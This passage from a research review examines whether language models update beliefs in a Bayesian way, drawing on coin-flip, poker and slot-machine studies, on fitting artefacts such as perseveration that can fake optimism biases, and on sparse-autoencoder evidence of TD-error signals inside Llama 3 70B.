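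The errors nearly disappeared when models wrote out the counts before answering. Three open-weight models that did so gave the 64 flips the weight of 58 to 67 flips, whether they saw a list or totals. Among newer commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave about the right weight to both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals 55 to 73 per cent of the weight it gave the list. Li and colleagues propose that a model re-estimates the answer from the text each time rather than keeping a running count of its evidence.

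Their experiments also help explain why flips outweighed a stated bias in the earlier study. When the share of heads in a list of 64 flips rose by 10 percentage points, Llama-3.1-8B's probability for heads as the next word rose by 7.4 points. When a source reported a rate 10 points higher, that probability rose by only 0.1 points. But when the researchers asked the model how many of the next 100 flips would be heads, its answer followed the report and hardly changed with the list. The finding that flips outweigh statements therefore depends on how researchers measure the model's belief.

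### Why a rational learner cannot expect its belief to rise

All these comparisons require a correct answer, but another test uses only the model's own probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, a learner's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs it might hold after the next piece of evidence, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. This is the martingale property.

Suppose a learner is 60 per cent sure that a coin lands on heads 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise thinks it lands on heads 20 per cent of the time. The chance of heads on the next flip is

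0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56

After heads, the learner's belief in the heads-favouring coin rises to 0.48/0.56, or 0.857. After tails, it falls to 0.12/0.44, or 0.273. The average is

0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60

The probability that the coin favours heads and lands on heads is 0.48, and the probability that it favours heads and lands on tails is 0.12. These two cases cover every way the coin can favour heads, so the result has to be 0.60. If a learner expected the next flip to raise its belief on average, it would already have a reason to raise it.

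The learner can still predict that its belief will probably rise, since heads is slightly more likely than tails. But the possible rise (0.257) is smaller than the possible fall (0.327) by just enough to make the expected change zero.

Unequal learning rates break this balance. If a learner thinks a machine pays out with probability m, it should expect its estimate to change by

m · α⁺ · (1 − m) − (1 − m) · α⁻ · m = (α⁺ − α⁻) · m · (1 − m)

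A learner with the rates fitted to Claude-1.2 in the first casino task (0.86 and 0.08) should expect its estimate to rise by almost 20 percentage points after one more play when m = 0.5. A martingale test could therefore detect an optimism bias without assuming anything about how the model makes choices. Tests so far have used coin flips, numbers and questions rather than wins and losses.

A learner can pass the test without being fully Bayesian. For example, a learner with a constant learning rate passes because α⁺ = α⁻, even if it forgets all but the last few flips.

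### The 2024 test and later replies

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied this idea to Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and several GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. In one experiment, they showed a model 50 coin-like outcomes and let it continue the sequence. The flips it generated contain no new information about the coin, so the average outcome should stay the same from the first generated flip to the last. They compared the results with the range a simulated Bayesian learner would produce.

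Most models stayed within the range over 25 invented outcomes, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but more of them fell outside it over 100. Most models also failed with continuous numbers, and both GPT models tested on short patient descriptions failed there too. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

The failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than those on short ones. The researchers point out that small errors accumulate when a model takes its own output as input. If it had a 1 per cent chance of making an error at each step, it would make at least one in 22 per cent of 25-step sequences and 63 per cent of 100-step sequences. A model could therefore use the outcomes in its prompt well and still fail the longer test.

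Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are not exactly Bayesian, since changing the order of the examples changes their predictions when it should not. They measure how much this reduces accuracy. After 256 two-outcome observations, predictions differed from the Bayesian ones by about 4 percentage points on average for Qwen2.5-7B and about 3 for Qwen2.5-14B. This is compatible with the 2024 results, because Chlon and colleagues scored single predictions from data given to the models, whereas the clearest drift in coin flips had appeared in long sequences that the models generated themselves.

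Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the martingale property on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in context. The model's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers the model had given separately removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it.

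Models that reason in writing violate Bayes' rule more persistently. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measured whether a model's current belief predicts how its belief will change at the next step of its reasoning. The tests used forecasting questions, debates from an online forum and decisions about academic papers, and a second model judged how strongly each step supported a conclusion. For a Bayesian, the slope of this relationship would be zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so models tended to become more confident in whatever they already favoured.

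Random errors by the judging model probably don't explain the positive slope. If the judge rates a first belief too high by chance, its next rating will tend to be lower, which makes the slope negative. On forecasting questions, slopes further from zero went along with less accurate predictions. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that a model started out too cautious and then rightly became more confident.

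### Opposite wordings of the same opinion

A change of wording that carries no information should not change how far an argument moves an opinion, even though opinions have no correct probability. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, with 391 people in the UK and six language models. The participants rated their agreement with a statement, read three Reddit comments about it and rated their agreement again. The researchers then gave each model a participant's profile and first rating, along with the comments that participant had read, and asked it to predict the second rating.

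Half of the participants saw a reversed version of each statement. For example, some rated the claim that everyone should receive a universal basic income, while others rated the opposing claim. The table shows how much average support for a basic income changed on the five-point scale, with ratings of the opposing claim reversed so that both versions measure support.

| Source of the update | Statement in favour | Statement against |
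|---|---|---|
| People | −0.43 | −0.36 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | −0.50 | −0.13 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | −0.54 | −0.05 |

The wording did not significantly affect people's updates on any of the three topics. It significantly affected both models here, and also Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Llama-3.3-70B when the topic was weight-loss drugs. In each case, the predicted opinions moved away from the statement on the page, compared with those under the opposite wording. The wording had no significant effect on the other three models.

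The results show that a model can apply a different update to the same comments when only the statement changes. They do not show that wording changed the models' own opinions, because the models were predicting someone else's. Across all topics, the models predicted changes of opinion more often than people made them, but the predicted changes were smaller. The models' rankings of the most convincing comments were unrelated to the participants' rankings, though the participants also disagreed widely with one another.

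### Beliefs about an opponent's cards

In poker, a player must infer hidden cards from what an opponent does. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B in two-player games and compared them with two Bayesian benchmarks. The first used only the cards to count which hands were still possible. The second also used the opponent's actions.

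Suppose that before any betting an opponent has a 60 per cent chance of a bad hand, and that they bet on 30 per cent of bad hands and 90 per cent of good ones. After a bet, the chance of a bad hand is

0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.54 = 0.33

If the opponent bluffs more, betting on 60 per cent of bad hands, the answer is 0.50. The second benchmark therefore depends on an assumption about how the opponent plays, and a model that made a different assumption could reach another answer without breaking Bayes' rule.

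The model's beliefs were closer to the cards-only benchmark than to the one that included actions. The difference was small, at 0.014 on a distance scale from 0 to 1, but well above zero (95 per cent confidence interval 0.011 to 0.017). The model changed its beliefs as play went on, but the changes were three to six times too large and barely correlated with the correct ones (about 0.06). Ilanyan and Jain describe the updates as nearly fixed in size, whatever the strength of the evidence.

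The model also gave "trash" hands a probability of 17 per cent, compared with 66 per cent in the benchmark. Ilanyan and Jain call this base-rate neglect, meaning that the model ignored how common such hands are to begin with. A different assumption about the opponent would not excuse this error, because how common the hands are depends on the cards.

Part of the problem may be that models state their beliefs inaccurately. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied the same Llama model and two others in a simplified three-player poker game. They could predict an opponent's card more accurately from the models' internal activity than from the models' answers when asked about it. A model that answers badly may therefore still have extracted some information from the play.

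### Simple and indirect evidence

The coin-flip results look much closer to Bayes' rule than the poker results, but the two sets of results do not directly conflict. Gupta and colleagues measured next-word probabilities in small models, while Ilanyan and Jain collected stated beliefs from a larger one. These two methods can give different results even for a single coin, as the comparison of listed flips with a reported rate showed.

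The tasks also require different calculations. Each coin flip adds one to a count, but to learn from a bet, a player must estimate how often the opponent would make it with each possible hand. Models might therefore be good at counting simple evidence but bad at weighing indirect evidence.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) call the earlier match with Bayes' rule "highly circumstantial". In *BayesBench*, they gave seven open-weight models 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation. The smaller models' reported probabilities often stayed too close to 50 per cent, while those of the larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 100. The smaller models could also give noticeably different answers when all the flips came in a single prompt.

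The second task tests how the same models use indirect evidence. A model saw 50 film ratings from an unknown user, along with the average ratings of four types of user. It then had to work out the user's type and predict the user's rating of another film. Neutral labels replaced the film titles, so knowledge of the films could not help. The table gives the distance between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones, from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (no overlap).

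| Model | User's type | Rating of another film |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest model in each family was the best at identifying the type of user, but its predicted ratings were much further from the Bayesian ones than the smallest model's were. Some gap was unavoidable, because the benchmark used the full spread of ratings for each type and the models were given only averages. That disadvantage was the same for every model, so it does not explain why the gap grew with size. Larger models may have put too much probability on a single rating, as they did with one side of the coin.

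These results suggest that models mainly struggle to turn an inference into the right probabilities for something else. They perform better when the prompt states how strong each piece of evidence is and they can reason before answering, as in the button task of Guiomar and colleagues. Without written reasoning, stating the strength is not always enough, since Gemma 3 12B was given its adviser's accuracy and still overreacted to opposing advice.

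## Simulations that test whether the asymmetry is rational or an artefact of the fitting

The evidence that Claude-1.2 learned more from wins than from losses comes entirely from its choices. Simulations can help to interpret this evidence because researchers write the simulated learner's rule themselves, so they know exactly how it treats each outcome. They can check whether unequal learning rates earn more reward, and whether the usual fitting method produces unequal rates for a learner that doesn't have them.

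### Where a learner with two rates settles

Suppose a machine pays 1 with probability p and otherwise pays nothing, and a learner plays it many times with a learning rate of a for wins and b for losses. If the current estimate is V, a win raises it by a · (1 − V) and a loss lowers it by b · V. The average change per play is

p · a · (1 − V) − (1 − p) · b · V

The estimate stops drifting when this equals zero, which gives the settling value already used for Claude-1.2, here with a payoff of 1:

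V = p · a / [p · a + (1 − p) · b]

Single outcomes still push the estimate above and below this value. Dividing V by 1 − V gives a simpler form:

V / (1 − V) = (a / b) · p / (1 − p)

The learner therefore misjudges the odds of winning by a constant factor, the ratio of its two rates. With the rates fitted to Claude-1.2 in the first casino task (0.86 and 0.08), the factor is 10.75. The table shows where a learner with these rates settles, next to one with equal rates and one with Claude-1.2's rates swapped.

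| Chance of winning | Equal rates | 0.86 for wins, 0.08 for losses | 0.08 for wins, 0.86 for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.46 |

The optimistic learner slightly widens the gap between the two poor machines, from 0.30 to 0.33, and shrinks the gap between the two good ones to 0.05, because no estimate can rise above 1. The pessimistic learner does the reverse. A player whose choices are partly random picks the better machine more often when the gap is wide, so optimism can help when rewards are rare and pessimism can help when they are common. Cazé and van der Meer made this argument in 2013.

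A moderate bias works better than an extreme one. For machines that win 10 and 40 per cent of the time, the gap is widest (0.42) when the learning rate for wins is about 3.7 times the learning rate for losses. For machines that win 25 and 75 per cent of the time, equal learning rates give the widest gap. This was the only unequal pair in the first casino task, where Claude-1.2's learning rates were furthest apart.

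However, a learner reaches these values after playing both machines many times, and one that sees only the results of its own choices may rarely try the worse machine. If the untried machine's value stays at 0.5, an optimistic learner with Claude-1.2's rates that has settled on the 75 per cent machine values it at 0.97, compared with 0.75 for an even-handed learner, so it is less likely to switch by chance. But if the optimistic learner starts on the 25 per cent machine, it comes to value that machine at 0.78 and has little reason to try the better one.

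### A bias that pays when choices are noisy

With full feedback, whether a bias helps no longer depends on how rare rewards are. Lefebvre and colleagues simulated learners that saw the results of both options, with one learning rate for confirming outcomes and another for disconfirming ones. They tried all 361 combinations of rates from 0.05 to 0.95, with 45 pairs of winning probabilities.

When choices were noisy, the best learners had a higher confirming rate than disconfirming rate. In games of 1,024 trials, they earned 1.6, 4.6 and 5.5 per cent more than a learner that averaged all the rewards it had seen, at inverse temperatures of 10, 5 and about 3.3 respectively (lower values mean noisier choices). As the noise increased, the best confirming rate rose from 0.15 to 0.35, while the best disconfirming rate stayed at 0.05. When the learners always chose the option they valued more, the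 averaging learner earned about 0.2 per cent more. The bias also increased earnings when the better option changed during the game or when the probabilities drifted.

The benefit comes from the values at which the learner's estimates settle. If a learner always plays the machine it values more, its estimate of that machine's payout odds settles at the true odds multiplied by the ratio of its confirming to its disconfirming learning rate, and its estimate for the other machine settles at the true odds divided by that ratio. In the second task's casinos, where the two machines paid out 90 and 60 per cent of the time or 40 and 10 per cent of the time, a ratio of 2 would widen the gap between the estimated payout probabilities from 0.30 to 0.52 in both cases.

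A stronger bias can trap the learner. If it wrongly prefers the worse machine, the same process inflates that machine's value, and above a critical ratio the mistake sustains itself. Lefebvre and colleagues derive this ratio for a learner without decision noise:

critical ratio = √{ [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₂ / (1 − p₂)] }

Here p₁ is the better machine's chance of winning and p₂ is the worse machine's. The critical ratio is about 2.4 in both kinds of casino.

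The researchers stress that the benefit depends on the amount of noise, and that an unbiased learner with less noise could do equally well. They also note that other causes of repeated choices might raise rewards in the same way. It is therefore unclear how far the result applies to Claude-1.2, which Schubert and colleagues ran at a sampling temperature of zero. Sampling added no randomness, but changes in the machines' letters and order may have had an effect similar to noise.

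Lefebvre and colleagues point out that human learning rates were similar whether rewards were rare or common, so people do not adapt their bias in the way that worked best in the partial-feedback simulations. The same comparison would be informative for language models, since a bias that serves to maximize reward should reverse in casinos where rewards are common.

### Small networks trained only on slot machines

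These simulations compare learners that mostly have fixed learning rates, so they can't show that a bias would help a learner that could use any rule. Schubert and colleagues therefore used meta-reinforcement learning to train small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to play the casino tasks. This method trains a network on many reward tasks so that it can learn a new one from its inputs alone.

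At the start of each training episode, a program drew each machine's chance of winning uniformly between 0 and 1. On each trial of the first task, the network received its previous choice, the resulting reward, the current casino and the time. It output a probability of choosing each machine and an estimate of future reward. After the episode, the training program adjusted the weights to increase the expected total reward across all such tasks. The networks for the other tasks also received a code marking each trial as free or forced and, where available, the unchosen machine's result.

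After 5,000 episodes, the researchers froze the networks' weights and tested them in the original casinos. The networks improved faster than both Claude-1.2 and people in all three tasks.

The fits showed the same three patterns as in Claude-1.2. With partial feedback, the networks had a higher learning rate for wins, and the two-rate model had an average posterior probability of 0.97. With full feedback, they had a higher learning rate for confirming results, by a larger margin than in Claude-1.2. In the task with forced choices, the model with unequal rates on free trials and a single rate on forced trials was the better of the two models, with a probability of 0.85.

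These networks were trained without text, so a network can develop the patterns without imitating how people write about their decisions. A language model may develop them differently, because it is trained on text rather than on thousands of slot machines.

### Two readings of the result

Schubert and colleagues conclude that asymmetric updating is rational in these tasks. They cite earlier work showing that networks trained in this way come close to the Bayes-optimal strategy, which is the best possible one. They reason that if such networks update asymmetrically, doing so must be a good strategy, and the optimism bias may not be a bias. They leave open whether language models would also update asymmetrically in tasks where it lowers their reward.

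One argument against this conclusion is that an exact Bayesian learner with a uniform prior only counts wins and losses, so it learns from both at the same rate. If the networks are close to Bayes-optimal, they must choose much as a player would that counts wins and losses equally and plans ahead. The fitted asymmetry would then describe the networks' choices but not their beliefs. Schubert and colleagues trained the networks because earlier simulations had covered only a narrow class of learning rules, but they then used that same class to describe what the networks had learned.

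*Bias or Optimality?* (2025) supports this argument because it reported a confirmation bias in the fits to a Bayesian learner's choices, but it does not show that the same thing happened in these networks. Researchers could test this by running an exact Bayesian player on the same casinos and fitting the same models to its choices.

A learner that treats wins and losses alike can still produce a fitted asymmetry if its learning rate shrinks with experience. The table compares the Bayesian estimate with two learners with constant rates, for a machine that wins three times and then loses three times.

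| Outcome | Bayesian | One rate (1/3) | Two rates (1/3 for wins, 0.15 for losses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Win | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Win | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Win | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Loss | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Loss | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Loss | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

After the second loss, the one-rate learner would switch to an untried machine valued at 0.5, while the two-rate learner and the Bayesian would stay. The two-rate learner tracks the Bayesian more closely, even though the Bayesian treats wins and losses alike, because the losses came later, when each outcome changed the Bayesian's estimate less.

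If the losses had come first, the fit would be biased in the opposite direction. But a player who loses at the start tends to leave that machine, so long runs on one machine usually begin with wins. Repeating a choice after a loss is evidence for a low learning rate for losses, but repeating it after a win is consistent with almost any learning rate for wins, so later wins do little to correct the fit. Ostwald and colleagues suggest that constant-rate models may have succeeded in psychology partly because they roughly approximate Bayesian estimates.

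The same reasoning could explain the results on the forced trials. When the networks chose freely, they mostly played machines that had done well, whereas the forced plays sampled both machines equally. A learner with no asymmetry could therefore look asymmetric on the free trials and symmetric on the forced ones.

The training program also affected what counts as "optimal", because it discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.8 per trial. In the first task, the next visit to the same casino came about four trials later on average, so its reward counted only about half as much as an immediate one. This makes exploration less useful than it would be if all 96 rewards counted equally, and the network may stay with a winning machine for that reason.

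### Other causes of a fitted asymmetry

Perseveration can have a much larger effect on the fit. Suppose a player starts with both machines at 0.5 and learns at a rate of 0.3 from wins and losses alike, with an inverse temperature of 5. Its choice rule also adds a bonus of 2 to whichever machine it played last:

P(repeat after a win) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(5 × 0.15 + 2))] = 0.94

P(repeat after a loss) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(−5 × 0.15 + 2))] = 0.78

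Without the bonus, these probabilities would be 0.68 and 0.32. A fit with the same inverse temperature but no repetition term would need a learning rate of 1.1 for wins to match 0.94, and a rate of −0.5 for losses to match 0.78. Rates must lie between 0 and 1, so the closest it can get is 1 for wins and 0 for losses. After one trial, a player who learns equally from wins and losses therefore appears extremely optimistic, learning only from wins.

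A wrong starting value can bias the fit in a similar way. Suppose a player expects nothing from a new machine and learns at a rate of 0.3 from every outcome. A first win raises its estimate from 0 to 0.3, and a first loss changes nothing. With an assumed starting value of 0.5, the same changes require a rate of 0.6 for wins and 0 for losses. If the player starts out expecting 1, the two fitted rates are swapped. Schubert and colleagues started both machines at the average reward, which would be wrong for a model that began with other expectations. The error matters less as the player gains experience.

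If a fit underestimates how deterministic a player's choices are, it can inflate the asymmetry between learning rates. With an inverse temperature of 30, a lead of 0.1 in value makes a player choose its favourite option 95 per cent of the time. If an upper limit holds the fitted inverse temperature at 5, the lead must be 0.6 to give the same probability. Unequal learning rates can help to create that larger lead by keeping the favourite's value high after losses. In Wang and colleagues' space-exploration study, the fitted inverse temperature nearly always reached its upper limit of 5, but they fitted only one learning rate, so the limit could not inflate an asymmetry.

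### Ten human experiments with a stricter test

One way to control for perseveration is to fit it alongside the two learning rates. Sugawara and Katahira (2021) did this with hybrid models in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, and concluded from simulations that the fit could separate perseveration from asymmetric updating.

Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, show that this isn't always enough. They reanalyzed ten experiments from four studies, including the human experiments that Schubert and colleagues adapted. Their test has four steps:

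1. They fit each participant's choices with a model that has perseveration but only one learning rate.
2. They simulate 1,001 sets of choices per participant from that model, so any asymmetry in them must be spurious.
3. They fit the simulated choices with the hybrid model and record the asymmetry it finds.
4. They draw 10,000 groups of the original size from these results, and check how often a group's average asymmetry is at least as large as the real one.

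Fitting the hybrid model to the simulated choices produced asymmetries for nearly all ten experiments, because part of the perseveration was mistaken for unequal learning. In simulations of one common design, this error disappeared only after about 7,000 trials, whereas the experiments usually have 200 to 400. Priors that pull the perseveration parameter towards zero raised the number of trials needed to about 100,000.

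The difference between the hybrid model's confirming and disconfirming rates was significant in six of the ten experiments under the usual test and in five under the stricter one. When the difference was divided by the sum of the two rates, the number of experiments with a significant result fell from eight to four. Across all ten experiments together, the asymmetry remained significant on both measures, so people do seem to learn somewhat more from outcomes that favour their choices.

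The original human results for the first casino task passed the stricter test on both measures. Those for the full-feedback task passed only on the simple difference, and those for the task with forced choices passed only on the scaled difference. The human results that Claude-1.2 appeared to match are therefore less certain for these two tasks than for the first.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues estimate that the average difference between the two learning rates in people is around 0.1. Claude-1.2's was 0.78 in the first task and 0.28 in the third. These larger differences could still come from perseveration, because Schubert and colleagues fitted no repetition term, and leaving it out can create far larger errors than the hybrid model makes.

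Some direct signs of biased learning are also ambiguous. In simulations, perseveration alone produced a strong preference between two equally good options and slow adaptation after the better option changed. Newer language models showed a strong preference of this kind in the space-exploration study with fixed probabilities, and some adapted slowly in the separate study where the better planet changed. Perseveration could explain both behaviours, so neither is good evidence that the models learn less from losses.

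### A human test without choices

Perseveration cannot affect an experiment in which people don't choose between options. In *Belief updating*, Barron told 222 participants the prior probability that a program had picked urn A rather than urn B. Urn A held five blue balls and three red, and urn B held three blue and five red. The participants then saw five balls, drawn one at a time with replacement, and stated the probability of urn A after each.

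For two of the three groups, urn A paid £10 and urn B only 10 pence, so a blue ball was good news. For the third group, both paid 10 pence. Barron measured the response to each colour with this equation:

log-odds after the ball = δ · (log-odds before it) ± γ · ln(5/3)

The sign is plus for a blue ball and minus for a red one, and each colour has its own γ. Under Bayes' rule, δ and both γs equal 1. On average, people's responses were close to Bayes' rule, and none of the groups responded significantly more to one colour than to the other. A comparison of beliefs after a single ball, made without assuming any equation, found no significant difference in any of 45 tests.

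Barron's main analysis excluded participants who often changed their belief in the wrong direction, but the full sample gave similar results. Of ten earlier economics papers that Barron reviews, three found a stronger response to good news, three found a stronger response to bad news, and four found no difference.

The null result fits the view that asymmetries in choice experiments come partly from the choices. It fits equally well with a bias that appears only when people have a choice of their own to defend, because Barron's participants did not pick the urn. Having participants state probabilities after making a choice would separate these explanations.

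### Predicting choices and reproducing them

A model can predict choices well without explaining how a player made them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) show this in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. They simulated a player with a single learning rate on a task where one option wins 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the probabilities swap halfway through the 100 trials. They then tried to predict the player's choices with a repetition model, which ignores rewards and repeats the previous choice with a fixed probability.

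The repetition model predicted each choice reasonably well when given the player's actual earlier choices, because the player usually stayed with its current option. In a generative test, where the model played the whole game itself, it did not adapt to the swap.

They mainly criticized Centaur, a Llama model that Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the simulated player's choices better than the original Llama. But when Centaur played the task itself, it adapted to the swap less well than the original, and in some runs it never changed options.

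The BIC comparisons for Claude-1.2 are predictive in the same sense, because the fit predicts each choice from Claude-1.2's real choices and outcomes on earlier trials. In a generative test, a two-rate learner with the fitted rates would play the casinos itself. Researchers could then compare its regret, and how often it switches after a loss, with Claude-1.2's.

### What the language-model studies checked

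Schubert and colleagues compared learning models, repeated each fit from 100 starting points, and ran the first task with other language models and formats. These checks make it unlikely that a failed fit or one unusual prompt produced the asymmetry. They do not rule out perseveration, which could occur in every language model and format. The paper reports no fit with a repetition term, no test of whether the fit recovers known learning rates, and no generative test.

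Wang and colleagues generated choices from their fitted model to check the space-exploration study, but they do not report how closely these matched the real choices. Their learning-rate estimates were highly reliable across runs, but an error could still have affected every run in the same way.

*CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology tasks for language models, uses the same fit to compute a standard measure of optimism bias, defined as the fitted learning rate for positive prediction errors minus the rate for negative ones. The fit has no term for repetition, so a language model that simply repeats its choices could score as optimistic. Such a term is easy to add. The Rescorla-Wagner model in *Centaur* (2024) has two learning rates, plus one term for the latest choice and another for how often the player has chosen each option.

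The relative-value experiments by Hayes and colleagues offer a different kind of control. In their five-task study, they fitted a learning rate for confirming results about three times the rate for disconfirming ones. If the prompts, like those in their earlier study, didn't tell the model which machine it had picked, the model had no record of a choice to confirm. It could have inferred its likely choices from the payoffs, but an artefact of the fitting seems a simpler explanation for the difference in rates.

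Vidal-Perez and colleagues propose a task that would test for biased learning without fitting a model. Two of its four options give 2 points on average and two give 1, and in each pair one option's points vary more than the other's. The player first learns with full feedback, always choosing between a better and a worse option, and then chooses between options with equal averages.

A learner with a confirmation bias overweights the high payoffs of the better options and the low payoffs of the worse ones, so it should prefer the more variable of the two better options and the less variable of the two worse ones. Perseveration predicts no preference in either case. Tracking relative value also predicts none, because the two better options beat the options they were paired with during learning equally often. Since the task separates confirmation bias from the other two tendencies, it would suit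 language models, which have shown signs of all three.

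## Evidence from inside the network

Fitted learning rates describe a model's choices, but different processes can produce the same choices. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can record the numbers the network computes as it reads the prompt, then change those numbers and see whether the choices change. Claude-1.2's weights are not public, so this evidence comes from other models.

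### Three ways a network could learn from a list of results

A network could treat its prompt as evidence about which kind of task it is in. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, express this view as

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) · p(c | x)

where x is the prompt, y is the output, and the sum runs over the concepts c that the model learned in training. In a slot-machine task, these might include "B is the better machine" and "the machines have just swapped". A network that learns by this kind of inference could change many choices after one telling result, including choices between options it has no new results for.

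A network could instead run an error-driven rule such as Rescorla-Wagner during the forward pass, the single pass through its layers that produces the next word. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a proof that, with suitable weights, each layer of a simplified transformer can perform one round of error correction on the results in the prompt. Suppose a machine's results average 0.6 and each layer corrects half of the remaining error. An estimate that starts at zero would reach 0.30 after one layer, 0.45 after two and 0.525 after three. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) extends the theory to the softmax attention in standard transformers.

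In the simplified version, every layer processes all the results together, so their order doesn't matter, and wins and losses count equally. This version therefore can't explain unequal learning rates or the strong influence of recent outcomes on some models. The proof also shows only what a transformer could do, so a language model trained on text may work differently.

The simplest possible mechanism is copying. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. Some, called induction heads, find an earlier passage that resembles the current one and raise the probability of whatever followed it. In a list of plays, such a head could favour the machine that appears most often, regardless of what it paid, which would look like perseveration. A head that copied mainly from lines reporting a win would produce something like a high learning rate for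 wins and a low one for losses, without computing any prediction error.

### Looking for a signal in the residual stream

A transformer processes text in a series of blocks. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every block reads this list and adds its output to it. In Llama 3 70B, the list has 8,192 numbers per token and passes through 80 blocks.

A single number in the list often helps represent several unrelated things. To separate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of features and then reconstructs the original from those features. The training penalizes reconstruction errors and total feature activity, so only a few features tend to be active at once. A researcher can check whether any feature's activity rises and falls with a prediction error, then switch that feature off by rebuilding the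 list without it.

### Three tasks for Llama 3 70B

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, used this method to look for temporal-difference (TD) errors. These are prediction errors that include expected future reward, so they suit tasks in which one choice leads to another:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

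Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ, between 0 and 1, weights future reward. The learner then adds α · δ to Q(s, a). This rule is called Q-learning, and with γ = 0 it becomes the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

In the first task, Llama chose Left or Right to enter an "Apple" or an "Orange" state, which gave no reward, and then chose Left or Right again for a reward. Suppose a learner values going Left at 0.4 and the best action in the Apple state at 1, and γ is 0.9. Going Left to the Apple state gives no reward, but the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the learner raises its value for Left before it receives any reward.

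Each of the 100 runs had 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven to help Llama explore. The 70B model often found the best route, while the 8B version stayed near chance. Q-learning described the 70B model's choices best, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better). Q-learning with γ = 0 scored 2,864, and a model that repeated frequent past actions scored 5,745, which is worse than guessing.

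This counts against pure copying, but not against a learner that also tends to repeat itself. A repetition model whose strength could be set to zero would never fit worse than guessing, so the comparison rules out only a strong, fixed tendency to repeat. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model in future work.

The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each block. The feature that best matched the TD error was in block 34. Its correlation with the error was 0.58, so it accounted for about a third of the variation. In example runs, the feature's activation jumped after unexpected rewards and when Llama entered an unexpected state that gave no reward. A feature that only tracked the latest reward would not have jumped in the second case.

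Switching off this feature before each choice made Llama perform significantly worse and choose less like a Q-learner. Switching off the feature in the same block that was least correlated with TD errors did not make Llama choose less like a Q-learner. This control would be weak if the uncorrelated feature was rarely active, because switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. A stricter control would switch off an equally active feature unrelated to TD errors. When the researchers held the TD feature at −10 instead of switching it off, later activity tracked both values and TD errors much less closely.

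In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of 50 Q-learning programs navigating a five-by-five grid. The programs gained one point for reaching the goal and lost one for any other step. Llama's predictions became less accurate when the researchers kept the moves but replaced the rewards with random ones, so it was not just copying sequences of moves. The researchers then switched off four features from block 40 onwards that had correlations of at least 0.75 with the TD error. This clearly reduced accuracy, while switching off four control features barely changed it.

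The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk among 15 named points in three clusters and predicted each next point. A TD rule can also learn this task, by estimating how often each point will come up in the near future. Llama's features matched these estimates better (top correlation 0.62) than they matched a simple record of which point follows which (0.49). The gap was larger for the corresponding error signals (0.60 against 0.18). Switching off the best-matching error feature lowered accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. The ceiling is 25 per cent if each point has four equally likely successors, as in the human experiment behind the task.

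Together, the results from these tasks are good evidence that Llama computes something close to a TD error and uses it. They don't show whether Llama has an optimism bias, because Demircan and colleagues did not analyse positive and negative errors separately. The researchers also used a separate autoencoder for each task, so the results can't show whether Llama uses the same feature for its own choices and another player's.

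### Later searches for error and reward signals

Demircan and colleagues called for replications in other language models. Later studies have found related signals, but the evidence that models use them to learn is mixed.

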